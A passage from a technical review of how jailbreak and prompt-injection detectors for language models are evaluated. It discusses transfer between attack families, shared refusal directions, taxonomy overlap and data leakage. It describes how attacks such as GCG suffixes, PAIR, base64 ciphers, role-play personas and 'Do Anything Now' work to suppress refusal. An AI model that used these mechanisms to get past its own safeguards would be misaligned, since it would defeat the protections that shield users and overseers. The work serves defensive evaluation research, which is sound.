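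When the test included the same methods as training, the best probes were over 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% on the others. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, on which all types of probe did better.

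These probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether a request was malicious. Every request was harmful, so a detector that flagged them all would have found every attack without helping to predict which would succeed. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems for prompt injection. It measures how each part of a model divides its attention between the developer's instructions and the outside data, then trains two probes on these measurements. One predicts whether an injection is present, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it. The paper reports near-perfect detection of injections. Low accuracy in the test of Kirch and colleagues is therefore little evidence that a malice detector would miss a new attack method.

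The drop in accuracy has another possible explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median method succeeded for 4% of requests and the best for 40%. Unless the data were balanced within each method, a probe could do well by recognising the methods that succeed most often. That would not help with a held-out method, where the probe has to predict which requests will succeed.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) looked for what jailbreaks have in common. For each type, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a model's activations on requests with and without the jailbreak. In the four models they studied most closely, the vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.49 to 0.66.

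They then took prompts that had jailbroken a model and subtracted a vector, often one derived from a different type of jailbreak, while the model answered. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14% on average, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it to between 57% and 71%.

Jailbreaks likely share a component that makes the request seem less harmful to the model. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors, subtracting what was left stopped far fewer jailbreaks on most models. On Vicuna-13B, 48% of the jailbreaks then succeeded, compared with 2% when the full vectors were subtracted. Removing the direction made almost no difference on MPT-7B, so making the request seem less harmful can't be the only mechanism.

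*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks. The researchers computed a "refusal feature", the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. All four attacks shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction to this feature. When the researchers reset the feature to its average value for plain harmful requests, nearly all the attacks stopped working.

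They also trained models to refuse harmful requests while the feature was removed, without using any jailbreak prompts. On Mistral-7B, all four attacks succeeded less often than after ordinary refusal training. The success rate fell from 57.5% to 16.6% for GCG, from 43.4% to 21.8% for PAIR, from 50.1% to 28.5% for AutoDAN and from 15.3% to 6.5% for the human-written jailbreaks.

### Do these studies disagree?

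These studies mostly measure different things. Kirch et al. tested whether a signal learned on some attacks predicts which attempts using another attack succeed. Ball et al. and Yu et al. tested whether successful attacks move the activations in a common direction, and whether undoing that movement restores refusal. Every jailbreak could make requests seem less harmful while something specific to each method determines whether the model complies.

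Ball and colleagues' results fit this. The jailbreaks that reduced apparent harmfulness the most were not the most successful, and one persona attack on Qwen reduced it only a little but succeeded about 96% of the time. A probe that found the shared component would therefore still have predicted success poorly.

Neither side's broader conclusion is fully secure. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes can't find. Ball and colleagues' subtraction test has a different weakness. They found that adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse even harmless questions, so a strong enough push in that direction might stop a jailbreak regardless of how it worked. Yu and colleagues' reset is more specific because it only returns the feature to its level for a plain harmful request.

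The shared-mechanism studies also cover a narrower range of attacks. Ball and colleagues left out base64, the letter-substitution code ROT13 and multi-turn attacks, and none of the four attacks in the other study relies on encoding the request. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, included an attack that hides requests in program code. They measured two directions in Llama-3.1-8B, one for recognising harm and one for refusing:

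| Attack | Recognition of harm | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR, a rewritten request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, a request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

These differences are the kind that Kirch and colleagues proposed, but they lie within a space simple enough for the other studies to find a common direction. Some of the conflict is also about names. According to Chua and colleagues, comparing harmful with harmless prompts gives a harmfulness direction at the last word of the request, but a refusal direction at the markers that follow it. A "refusal feature" in one paper and a "harmfulness vector" in another may therefore be more similar than their names suggest, or less similar.

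A more basic problem with defining families by mechanism is that the mechanism depends on the model as well as the attack. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) looked at cases in which an attack made the most likely first token of the answer a risky one, and checked whether that token was among the model's 100 most likely first tokens for the plain request. In Gemma 4, 75.6% of the risky tokens were not on that list. In Qwen 3.8, 56.7% were on the list but became risky only in the context of the attack. The same nine kinds of prompt alteration produced both results, so attacks that share a mechanism on one model may not share one on another.

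Jailbreaks also transfer between models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 33 strategies on 20 models. A jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, more reliably when the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. This is good evidence that models share weaknesses, but it doesn't show that two attacks exploit the same weakness or that a defence against one would stop the other.

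### Whether defending against one helps against the other

A transfer matrix is a direct way to answer that question. In an invented example, a company trains three copies of a detector, each on harmless English prompts and one kind of jailbreak, and measures recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Trained on | Tested on ciphers | Tested on translations | Tested on role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 95% | 35% | 5% |
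| Translations | 88% | 93% | 6% |
| Role-play | 10% | 8% | 94% |

To compare the cells, the company can express each result as a share of what training on the test attack itself would achieve:

transfer(A → B) = (r_AB − b_B) / (r_BB − b_B)

Here r_AB is the recall on B after training on A, and b_B is the recall on B without training on any attack. If b_B is 1% throughout, transfer is 87/94, or 93%, from translations to ciphers and 34/92, or 37%, from ciphers to translations.

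The relation is asymmetric because the copies learned different cues. The copy trained on translations flags text that isn't English, including ciphers. The copy trained on ciphers flags strings that aren't words in any language, and most translations contain few of those. Role-plays are written in ordinary English, so neither copy catches many of them.

If the company puts two attacks in the same family only when transfer exceeds 80% in both directions, it gets three families. If one direction is enough, it gets two, with ciphers and translations in one and role-play in the other. Neither grouping shows which direction the transfer runs, and that matters for a held-out test. Ciphers are new to this detector only if translations are also kept out of training, but translations are still fairly new to it even when ciphers are in the training data.

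The grouping also depends on the defence. Suppose that a second detector first decodes or translates every prompt into plain English and then judges the request. It might reach 80% or more in all nine cells, and the three attacks would then be one family. (The 184-family malware matrix depended much less on the detector.)

Ibrahim and colleagues' results on handwritten digits contain a real 3 × 3 matrix. The figures are accuracy under attack:

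| Training | L1 PGD | L2 PGD | L∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| L1 PGD | 96.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| L2 PGD | 96.8% | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| L∞ PGD | 44.0% | 10.0% | 59.2% |

The first row shows that the undefended network already withstood this weak L1 attack, and training on L1 itself added only 1.3 points. Without that row, L2 training would seem to give excellent protection against L1 attacks. The formula would give 100% transfer, although there was almost no gain to transfer. Transfer can also be negative. Training on L∞ more than halved accuracy against L1 attacks. The drop in accuracy on unaltered digits, from 98.1% to 84.4%, explains only part of this.

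With language models, the answer can change with the model being defended. Yu and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with R2D2, which trains a model on prompts found by GCG. The figures are attack success rates:

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% |
| Mistral-7B | R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% |
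| Llama-3-8B | R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% |

On Mistral, training on GCG helped greatly against GCG but very little against PAIR, which suggests that the two attacks belong to different families. On Llama, the same training helped more against PAIR than against GCG. The two kinds of training may differ in more than their use of GCG prompts, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

High numbers throughout a matrix don't prove that attacks are alike, either. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) searched for prompts that beat each of seven defences, then tried every set of prompts on every defence. The defence being scored accounted for 97.7% of the variance in the results, while the search that produced the prompts accounted for only 0.7%. Much of the apparent transfer came from defences that were weak against everything. A matrix of training and test families has the same problem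 when one test attack is easy for every detector, which is why the formula subtracts b_B.

### What each criterion is good for

Procedure is the only criterion that a researcher can apply before running any experiment, so it is useful for cataloguing attacks and for committing to a held-out set before anyone knows which choice would make the defence look better.

Comparing attacks by their reachable sets, the inputs each attack can produce, is best for guarantees. If every test attack lies within the training threat model, the test may still reveal poor training or a weak search, but it can't support a claim about unforeseen attacks.

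Checking whether a classifier can tell two attacks apart is a quick first step. If even a strong classifier can't, holding one out while training on the other is unlikely to be much of a test of robustness to unseen attacks. If it can, the attacks may still be too similar for the test to be meaningful.

Knowing how an attack works helps researchers guess where a defence will fail. Yu and colleagues found that the GCG prompts that still beat their defence often pushed the model into Italian or slang, far from the standard English requests used to compute the refusal feature. This suggests testing the defence with other languages and registers, whatever algorithm produces the prompts.

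Transfer is closest to what a buyer wants to know, and is the best basis for deciding which attacks to hold out together. But if a researcher defines families as the groups between which a defence does not transfer, that same defence will do badly on a held-out family by definition. It is safer to build the groups with one defence and test another, as Patel and colleagues did with MalConv and XGBoost.

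## How can a taxonomy hide overlap between families?

Measuring transfer between every pair of attacks takes a lot of compute, so researchers choosing a family to hold out may take the families from a published taxonomy. Most taxonomies are designed to describe attacks, count them or check what a benchmark covers. Counting only requires that each attack appear exactly once, but a held-out split also requires that no training example use the held-out technique.

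*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from 932 papers on language-model security. It lists GCG and "adversarial suffix" as separate attacks because GCG is an algorithm that produces such suffixes. This prevents double counting, but someone who split training and test data by this list could hold out GCG and still train on its suffixes under the other name.

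### One label for each attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. As Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe, it gives chat models harmful requests in plain form and then the same requests inside jailbreaks. Across eight models, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark's taxonomy has four families, which divide into eight categories and seventeen mechanisms:

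- Perturbation rewords or misspells the request.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code such as base64 or in a data format.
- Overt carriers tell the model to drop its rules or to play a role.
- Composition and ordering arranges the parts of the prompt, for example by cutting the request into fragments or placing it in a harmless-looking scenario.

*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, February 2026) introduced the taxonomy, which places each attack under its dominant mechanism only. The paper gives three reasons for this. When categories overlap, two people may label the same prompt differently, which makes the success rate for each category unreliable. A prompt that appears in several categories also makes the benchmark's coverage look larger than it is. Finally, results from different releases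 are comparable only if old prompts keep their labels as the taxonomy grows.

These are good reasons for a benchmark. MLCommons does not train a defence on some of the families and test it on others, so single labels cause no leakage there. But they lose information about composite attacks. A role-play prompt with its request in base64 must go under either overt carriers or encoding abuse. If it goes under encoding abuse, a researcher who later holds out overt carriers will train on a role-play without knowing it.

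The February paper excludes prompts in which no technique clearly dominates, leaving them for a later version. This avoids the hardest labelling decisions, but the composite attacks that remain still contain techniques besides the dominant one. The taxonomy also has no place for evenly mixed attacks, which a real attacker could use.

The benchmark labels attack methods rather than individual prompts, and one method can produce several kinds of prompts. PAIR, for example, may produce a role-play for one request and an appeal to authority for the next, and both prompts would have the same label.

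A single label doesn't guarantee agreement either. Iyer and colleagues also placed attacks in a table of four attacker goals and six types of technique. Two people chose the same cell for 86.1% of the 115 attacks that both of them labelled. When a second language model re-sorted 200 attacks, it agreed with the first on the goal for 94.5% of them, but on the exact cell for only 80.5%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about the technique, which is the part that matters for a split. (Antivirus products disagree about malware families in much the same way.)

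### Role play held out but still in training

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 jailbreak prompts in five families of 200: role play, ciphers, translation, fragments and persuasion. Each prompt has one label, for its dominant technique. A researcher holds out the role-play family and trains a detector on the other 800 prompts. A quarter of those prompts use role play as a second technique. For example, a persuasion prompt might have a fictional doctor claim authority. The training data therefore contains 200 prompts that use role play, as many as the test set.

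To find out how much this matters, the researcher could train two more copies of the detector and test all three on the same 200 held-out prompts. The recall figures here are invented too:

| Training data | Attack prompts | Prompts with role play | Recall on held-out role play |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts from the other four families | 800 | 200 | 86% |
| A random 600 of those | 600 | about 150 | 85% |
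| Only those without role play | 600 | 0 | 48% |

The second row shows that using a smaller training set lowers recall by only one point. The other 37 points are lost by removing the role-play prompts that the labels had hidden. A paper that reported only the first row would claim 86% recall on an unseen family, but recall was 48% without any role play in training.

Smaller shares can do the same in a taxonomy with more families. With n families of m prompts each, if a share q of the prompts outside the held-out family also use its technique, training contains

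q × (n − 1) × m

hidden examples. That equals the size of the test set when q = 1/(n − 1), which is 25% for five families, 9% for twelve and about 6% for seventeen.

A quarter is a plausible assumption for role play. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 students tried to make an Italian language model misbehave, and the researchers labelled every technique in each of 1,364 conversations. Role play was combined with other techniques 331 times, which is about 24% of the number of conversations. Conversations that used any technique used 1.9 families on average. Each conversation had about three attack prompts, so two labels on a conversation do not always mean that one prompt combined both techniques.

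An experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues suggests how much 200 examples can affect detection of an attack. One of their detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones built like SAA, an attack that puts the request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. None of the replacements came from the SAA test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. The table shows how many SAA prompts the detector caught at a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

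| Protected model | Original references | 200 ordinary replacements | 200 SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |

On three of the four models, replacing a quarter of the malicious references with examples of SAA was enough to take the detector from almost always missing SAA to catching it most or all of the time. The replacements were full examples of SAA, not other attacks that contained some of it, so hidden role-plays might have a weaker effect. The Mistral result also shows that more examples of an attack don't always help.

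### Categories of very different breadth

Even if every attack used only one technique, categories could differ so much in breadth that holding out one family would be a different test each time. The taxonomy in Iyer and colleagues' audit, published in May 2026, has 507 bottom-level categories for 2,521 attacks. Sixty categories each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest, for adversarial changes to images, contains 126. Another 106 contain no attacks from the papers, because the researchers added them for threats that seemed possible.

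Holding out the image category would remove 126 attacks from training, while holding out a narrow category might remove a single attack and leave the most similar attacks in. The narrow test would usually be easier, yet a mean over categories would give both tests the same weight. Image researchers would probably divide those 126 attacks by norm or by algorithm. Iyer and colleagues themselves recommend splitting the broadest categories.

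Tehabsim and colleagues' November 2026 study errs in the other direction by counting three versions of one persuasion attack as separate families. The study took its twelve jailbreak families from the MTK software release, but its own description groups them into eight kinds of attack. It also groups PAIR with TAP, since both use a language model to refine the prompt, and SAA with GCG, since both add a suffix.

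The table gives MTK's detection rates for the persuasion and suffix attacks, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts. The reference prompts are the original ones.

| Family | Prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, written by GPT-3.5 | 19 | 73.7% | 68.4% | 36.8% | 52.6% |
| Persuasion, written by GPT-4 | 44 | 68.2% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 47.7% |
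| Persuasion, written by Llama-2 | 37 | 24.3% | 40.5% | 32.4% | 27.0% |
| SAA | 500 | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 500 (42 for Llama-2) | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |

The three persuasion families have only 100 prompts between them, but in this case their extra weight barely distorts the mean, because the detector's results on persuasion happen to be fairly close to its average. Counting them as one family would raise the mean by between 0.1 points (on Llama-2) and 3.8 points (on Mistral).

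The overlap would matter more in a leave-one-family-out test. Tehabsim and colleagues didn't run one, and their main tests used none of the twelve families as training or reference data. If someone did run one, then for seven of the twelve families, the training data would still include another family of the same kind. For example, a detector trained on persuasion prompts generated by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 would be tested on "unseen" persuasion prompts generated by GPT-4.

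There is still a case for reporting the three versions separately. The detector caught fewer of the prompts written by Llama-2 than of the other two versions on all four models. A combined figure would hide this difference, although the groups are so small that one prompt can move a result by up to five points. But if differences in detection justified counting separate families, there would be a stronger case for separating SAA and GCG. On Llama-3, MTK caught 95.2% of GCG prompts and almost no SAA prompts, although both attacks add a suffix. The number of families in a list is therefore a poor guide to how many different things a test covers.

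### Sorting by technique, cause or crime

Taxonomies also differ in what they sort by. Giarrusso and colleagues sort attacks by technique into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They use "data poisoning" to mean misleading the model with material in the conversation, not tampering with its training.

The researchers filed attacks under an eighth heading, "automatic attacks", when the students used ready-made strings from an optimisation algorithm. They describe this heading as a separate dimension because it records how someone made the prompt, not how the prompt works. However, their definition of the obfuscation family also includes strings found by optimisation, so a GCG suffix counts as obfuscation under that definition but is labelled an automatic attack in the data. Holding out obfuscation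 by its label would leave those strings in training.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) sorts attacks by why the model fails. In this scheme, a cipher works through mismatched generalization, meaning that the model learned to read ciphers in general training but its safety training didn't cover them. "Do Anything Now", a prompt that asks the model to ignore ethical considerations, works through competing objectives, because following instructions conflicts with avoiding harm. GCG exploits a lack of adversarial robustness, in which small changes to the input produce very different behaviour.

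A taxonomy like this could tell a defender what to repair, but only if the cause of every attack is correctly diagnosed, and the evidence on what happens inside models is still mixed. Its fourth category, mixed attacks, covers those that combine at least two of the other groups, which is more accurate than assigning them a single cause. But if this category is held out, the techniques that make up each mixed attack remain in training. The result would be some evidence about robustness to new combinations of known techniques, but little about robustness to new techniques. Conversely, if competing objectives are held out, mixed attacks that rely on them remain in training.

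Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) sort jailbreak prompts by the crime they ask about, such as phishing or malware, and apply the same techniques to every request. A split by these labels would hold out topics but leave every technique in the training set.

The table shows what would happen to GCG under each scheme. Maple and colleagues do not publish which attacks they use, so the first row relies on the February paper's description of adversarial triggers, which fits GCG's suffixes.

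| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | GCG's family | Also held out with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | How the prompt changes | Perturbation | Misspellings, paraphrases |
| Giarrusso and colleagues, by definition | Technique | Obfuscation | Misspellings, base64, translation |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Cause of failure | Adversarial robustness | AutoDAN, TAP |
| Iyer and colleagues, main taxonomy | Role in the literature | Attack generation | AutoDAN, PAIR |
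| Hossain and colleagues | Crime requested | Depends on the request | Other attacks about the same crime |

Someone who held out "GCG's family" would train on base64 under the first scheme but not under the second. Iyer and colleagues even classify GCG in two ways. One is in their table of goals and techniques, which puts GCG under obfuscation because its strings get past input filters. Both classifications are reasonable for their purpose, but they lead to different training sets.

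Taxonomies also classify role play differently because they use different criteria. In the MLCommons taxonomy, Maple and colleagues put role play under overt carriers and scenario framing under composition and ordering. Giarrusso and colleagues put both in the impersonation family. Suppose a test holds out the family that contains role play. A scenario-framing prompt, such as one that presents a harmful request as part of a research project, would stay in the training data under the MLCommons taxonomy but be removed under Giarrusso and colleagues' taxonomy.

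A single taxonomy may also switch criteria. Within the perturbation family, the February paper separates paraphrases written by hand for one prompt from those generated automatically for reuse. This distinction is useful for describing attackers, but the resulting texts could be nearly identical. A detector receives only the text, so a split between these categories might test very little.

### Labelling every part

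One way to handle this overlap is to describe each attack by its parts. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) represents each jailbreak as a chain of text transformations, such as translating a request and then placing it in a story. A role-play prompt encoded in base64 is then recorded as two transformations, and researchers don't have to decide which one is dominant. This representation also separates the attack from the harmful request, so researchers can hold out either one.

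A dataset can follow the same idea by giving each prompt x a set of labels C(x). To hold out technique c, the researcher then

1. trains only on prompts for which c is not in C(x)
2. tests on prompts for which C(x) contains only c
3. tests separately on composite attacks, for which C(x) contains c and at least one other technique.

In the role-play example, this moves the 200 hidden role-plays from training into the test for composite attacks. The original 200 role-play prompts need checking too, since some may also use a second technique. Composites and pure role-plays are scored separately because a detector may catch a coded role-play by its cipher, which appeared in training. If the detector catches 90% of the composites but only 48% of the pure role-plays, it probably relies on the familiar parts of the composites to catch them.

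The labels also allow a test of new combinations. Training would include prompts that use either a cipher or a role-play, but not both, and the test would use prompts that combine them. This is realistic, since Giarrusso and colleagues found that most of the conversations they collected combined techniques, but it supports a narrower claim than holding out a technique altogether.

Separating an attack's parts can also show which one defeats a detector. Tehabsim and colleagues combined SAA's template and suffixes with 850 different harmful requests, then tested the same requests without the suffixes. Removing the suffixes raised MTK's detection rate from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama-3 and from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama-2, so on these models the suffixes had concealed requests that the detector would otherwise have caught. On Vicuna the rate rose only from 1.8% to 6.7%, so something else must also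 have been hiding those prompts. A detector that scores well on each part alone may therefore still miss the combination.

The main practical drawback is less data for training and testing. In Giarrusso and colleagues' collection, impersonation appears in 696 of the 1,364 conversations, so holding it out would remove 51% of them from training. Tests on conversations that use only one technique would also be small. The technique students most often used alone, presenting a request as harmless research or something similar, appears by itself in only 51 conversations. With that many, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points in either direction. A researcher could write more single-technique prompts to fill the gap, but these might be less varied than real attacks.

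Complete labels are also hard to get. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 91 successful jailbreak conversations and asked it to name the techniques. On average, it found 22% of the families human annotators had listed, and 26% when given the taxonomy. Newer models may do better, but every missed label can leave a held-out technique in the training data. If annotators found 80% of the 200 hidden role-plays in the earlier example, 40 would remain.

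Even a few overlapping prompts can affect a detector's results. In MTK's references for Llama-2, three malicious prompts with formatting errors happened to resemble SAA prompts. Replacing them made the detector worse at ranking SAA attacks above harmless prompts but had little effect on its low detection rate at the 5% threshold.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a part. Doumbouya and colleagues' notation includes a general-purpose step that can add almost any text before or after a request, so two attacks may share that step and have nothing else in common. Even perfect part labels would not show when a detector responds similarly to two different parts, as with translations and ciphers in the invented transfer matrix.

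## What still leaks when families are kept apart?

Even if a researcher labels every technique correctly and removes all role play from training, the held-out role-plays may still contain the same harmful requests as the training prompts, or come from the same public collection. A detector can use these overlaps to score well even if it can't recognise role play. There are at least six kinds of overlap, and each needs its own check.

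| What training and test share | How it can raise the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | The detector recognises the request and ignores the technique | Keep each request on one side of the split, and search for reworded copies |
| Templates | The detector recognises fixed wording around the request | Test on templates that no training prompt uses |
| Source dataset | The detector recognises one collection's formatting or topics | Leave out one dataset at a time, and see whether a classifier can name a prompt's dataset |
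| Generator | The detector recognises the style of the program that wrote the attacks | Have people or another program write the test attacks |
| Source of harmless prompts | The detector lets familiar harmless prompts through and flags everything else | Take harmless test prompts from a source that is absent from training |
| Earlier training | The base model or published detector met the attack before the experiment began | Search any published training data, and write new attacks |

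### Requests and templates

Shared requests and templates are visible in the text, but a search for identical prompts can miss all of them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, looks for near-copies by calculating

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of eight-character runs in two texts. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Among 200 questions on hazardous topics, no two were identical, but 38 were redundant at a threshold of 0.8. Researchers can deal with near-copies by holding out whole groups of them, as *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) does when it sets the threshold of a prompt-injection detector. A request that someone has completely reworded will still escape this check, so researchers also need to compare meanings.

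If a test family contains only one harmful request, a detector's score on the whole family could depend on how it reacts to that request. In the released data that Tehabsim and colleagues used, all 500 SAA prompts contain the same request and differ mainly in their suffixes. This was one reason for rebuilding the attack with 850 requests. The MTK detector's results hardly changed, going from 11.4% to 11.2% on Llama-2 and from 100% to 99.9% on Mistral. This suggests that using a single request had not distorted the earlier results, which could not have been determined from the original 500 prompts alone.

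### Sources and writers

Two datasets with different names may have the same origin. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a detector on a public dataset of jailbreak and harmless prompts, then tests it on 200 prompts from a collection called In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. The paper describes the test as distinct from the training data, but mentions that the training dataset drew its jailbreaks from that same collection, so some of the test prompts may have been in the training data. To avoid this, researchers have to trace each dataset to where its prompts first appeared.

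If one program writes several attack families, it may leave the same style in all of them. For *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the text from the source collections, including the harmless prompts. This is better than having a language model write only the attacks, because the model's style would then reveal which prompts are attacks. But the same model rewrote both the training data and the held-out attacks, so the scores may not carry over to text written by people.

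Harmless prompts can leak too. MTK's reference data includes 300 prompts from Dolly, a set of curated instructions that Tehabsim and colleagues also used to set thresholds. Those thresholds were too low for real users' prompts, so they inflated both recall and false positives. Their probe was trained on the same 300 prompts. On Llama-2, it caught an average of 95.4% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, but 70.5% with a threshold set on real users' prompts. Familiarity with Dolly is probably not the whole explanation, since a filter that flags improbable text and uses no reference prompts also had too many false positives.

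*Adversarial validation*, which involves training a classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts, can show whether several of these overlaps exist. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) includes it among ten diagnostics for a detector. With a held-out family, the classifier should succeed on the attacks because the technique is new, so its result on the harmless prompts is more informative. If it can't tell the harmless training prompts from the harmless test prompts, the test provides little evidence about false positives on unfamiliar traffic.

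### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin measured the effect of drawing training and test prompts from the same datasets. The study used 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password, as well as ordinary prompts and emails. Fomin trained a probe to separate malicious from harmless prompts using Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of each user message, and tested it in two ways. Five-fold cross-validation used each random fifth of the prompts once as the test set, so every dataset appeared in both training and test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing held out one whole dataset per round and trained on the rest. Fomin merged two very similar password datasets, which left 17 rounds.

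The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets left out, so the chance that a random attack scores below a random harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. The table gives accuracy for the six with an official test set. The two columns use somewhat different samples of each dataset.

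| Dataset | Other prompts from it in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire (attacks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (attacks and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

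Accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on average on five datasets that contain both classes, so datasets with only one class don't account for the whole gap.

The drop in AUC may overstate how much worse the probes became at ranking prompts. The AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. But ranking was also poor within BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, where the AUC was 0.655.

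Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. A sparse autoencoder turns activations into a much longer list of mostly zero values, each meant to represent one concept. With the raw activations that the main probe used, the classifier was right 89.1% of the time. As with the classifier that guessed image attacks, this shows that the information is present, but not that the detector relies on it.

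### Leaving out whole categories

A dataset may be new to the detector even though a very similar one is in the training data. Fomin therefore also left out whole categories of datasets, one category at a time.

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
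| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench, two lists whose prompts produce similar activations. When Fomin left only one list out of training, the other made up for the missing one, but leaving out both lowered accuracy by 26.5 points. The smaller training set can't explain the drop, since the two lists have only 920 prompts between them.

Training on one of the two jailbreak datasets gave almost no help on the other, so leaving out one dataset was about as hard a test as leaving out the whole jailbreak category. For harmful requests, leaving out one dataset was a much easier test than leaving out the category. A leave-one-dataset-out score may therefore measure performance on a known family in one category and on something close to a new family in another.

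The category averages also hide gains and losses on individual datasets. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of emails with injected instructions, rose by 9.9 points when training also excluded the other two injection datasets, so training on those related attacks had apparently made the probe less accurate on LLMail.

### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways of making the probe less dependent on particular datasets. One trained it against a second classifier that predicted which dataset an example came from. Others gave datasets or categories different weights, balanced the two classes, or removed suspicious features. The changes in overall results ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 points, far too little to close the gap. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better versions might help more.

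In the least successful but most informative attempt, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 21.4 points, but it fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, whose attacks hide in the output of software tools. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to recognise attacks, which makes sense because a dataset with one kind of attack can be identified partly by those attacks.

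To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin compared the weight w_j of each feature in a probe trained on everything with its weight w_j^(−i) after leaving out dataset i:

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0 in the full probe. Leaving out one particular dataset lowers the weight to 0.4, while leaving out any other keeps it near 4.0. Then r_j is 0.1, and most of the feature's weight came from that one dataset. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most important features counted as shortcuts, and other cut-offs gave between 7 and 28. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

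The study also doesn't test adaptive attackers, and its results depend on which datasets it includes. An audit found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. Fomin writes that leaving out a dataset eliminates this leakage, but copies of its prompts in other datasets would stay in the training data. The scores on harmless prompts are therefore probably a little too high.

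### What 24 examples taught a detector

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, controlled many of these overlaps in advance. The dataset contains 5,441 synthetic prompts. Most consist of a task, such as summarising a text, and a quoted document, with an extra instruction inside or after the document. Attacks and harmless instructions occur in both places, so position is little help in predicting the label. Some harmless prompts also use words common in attacks, such as "ignore".

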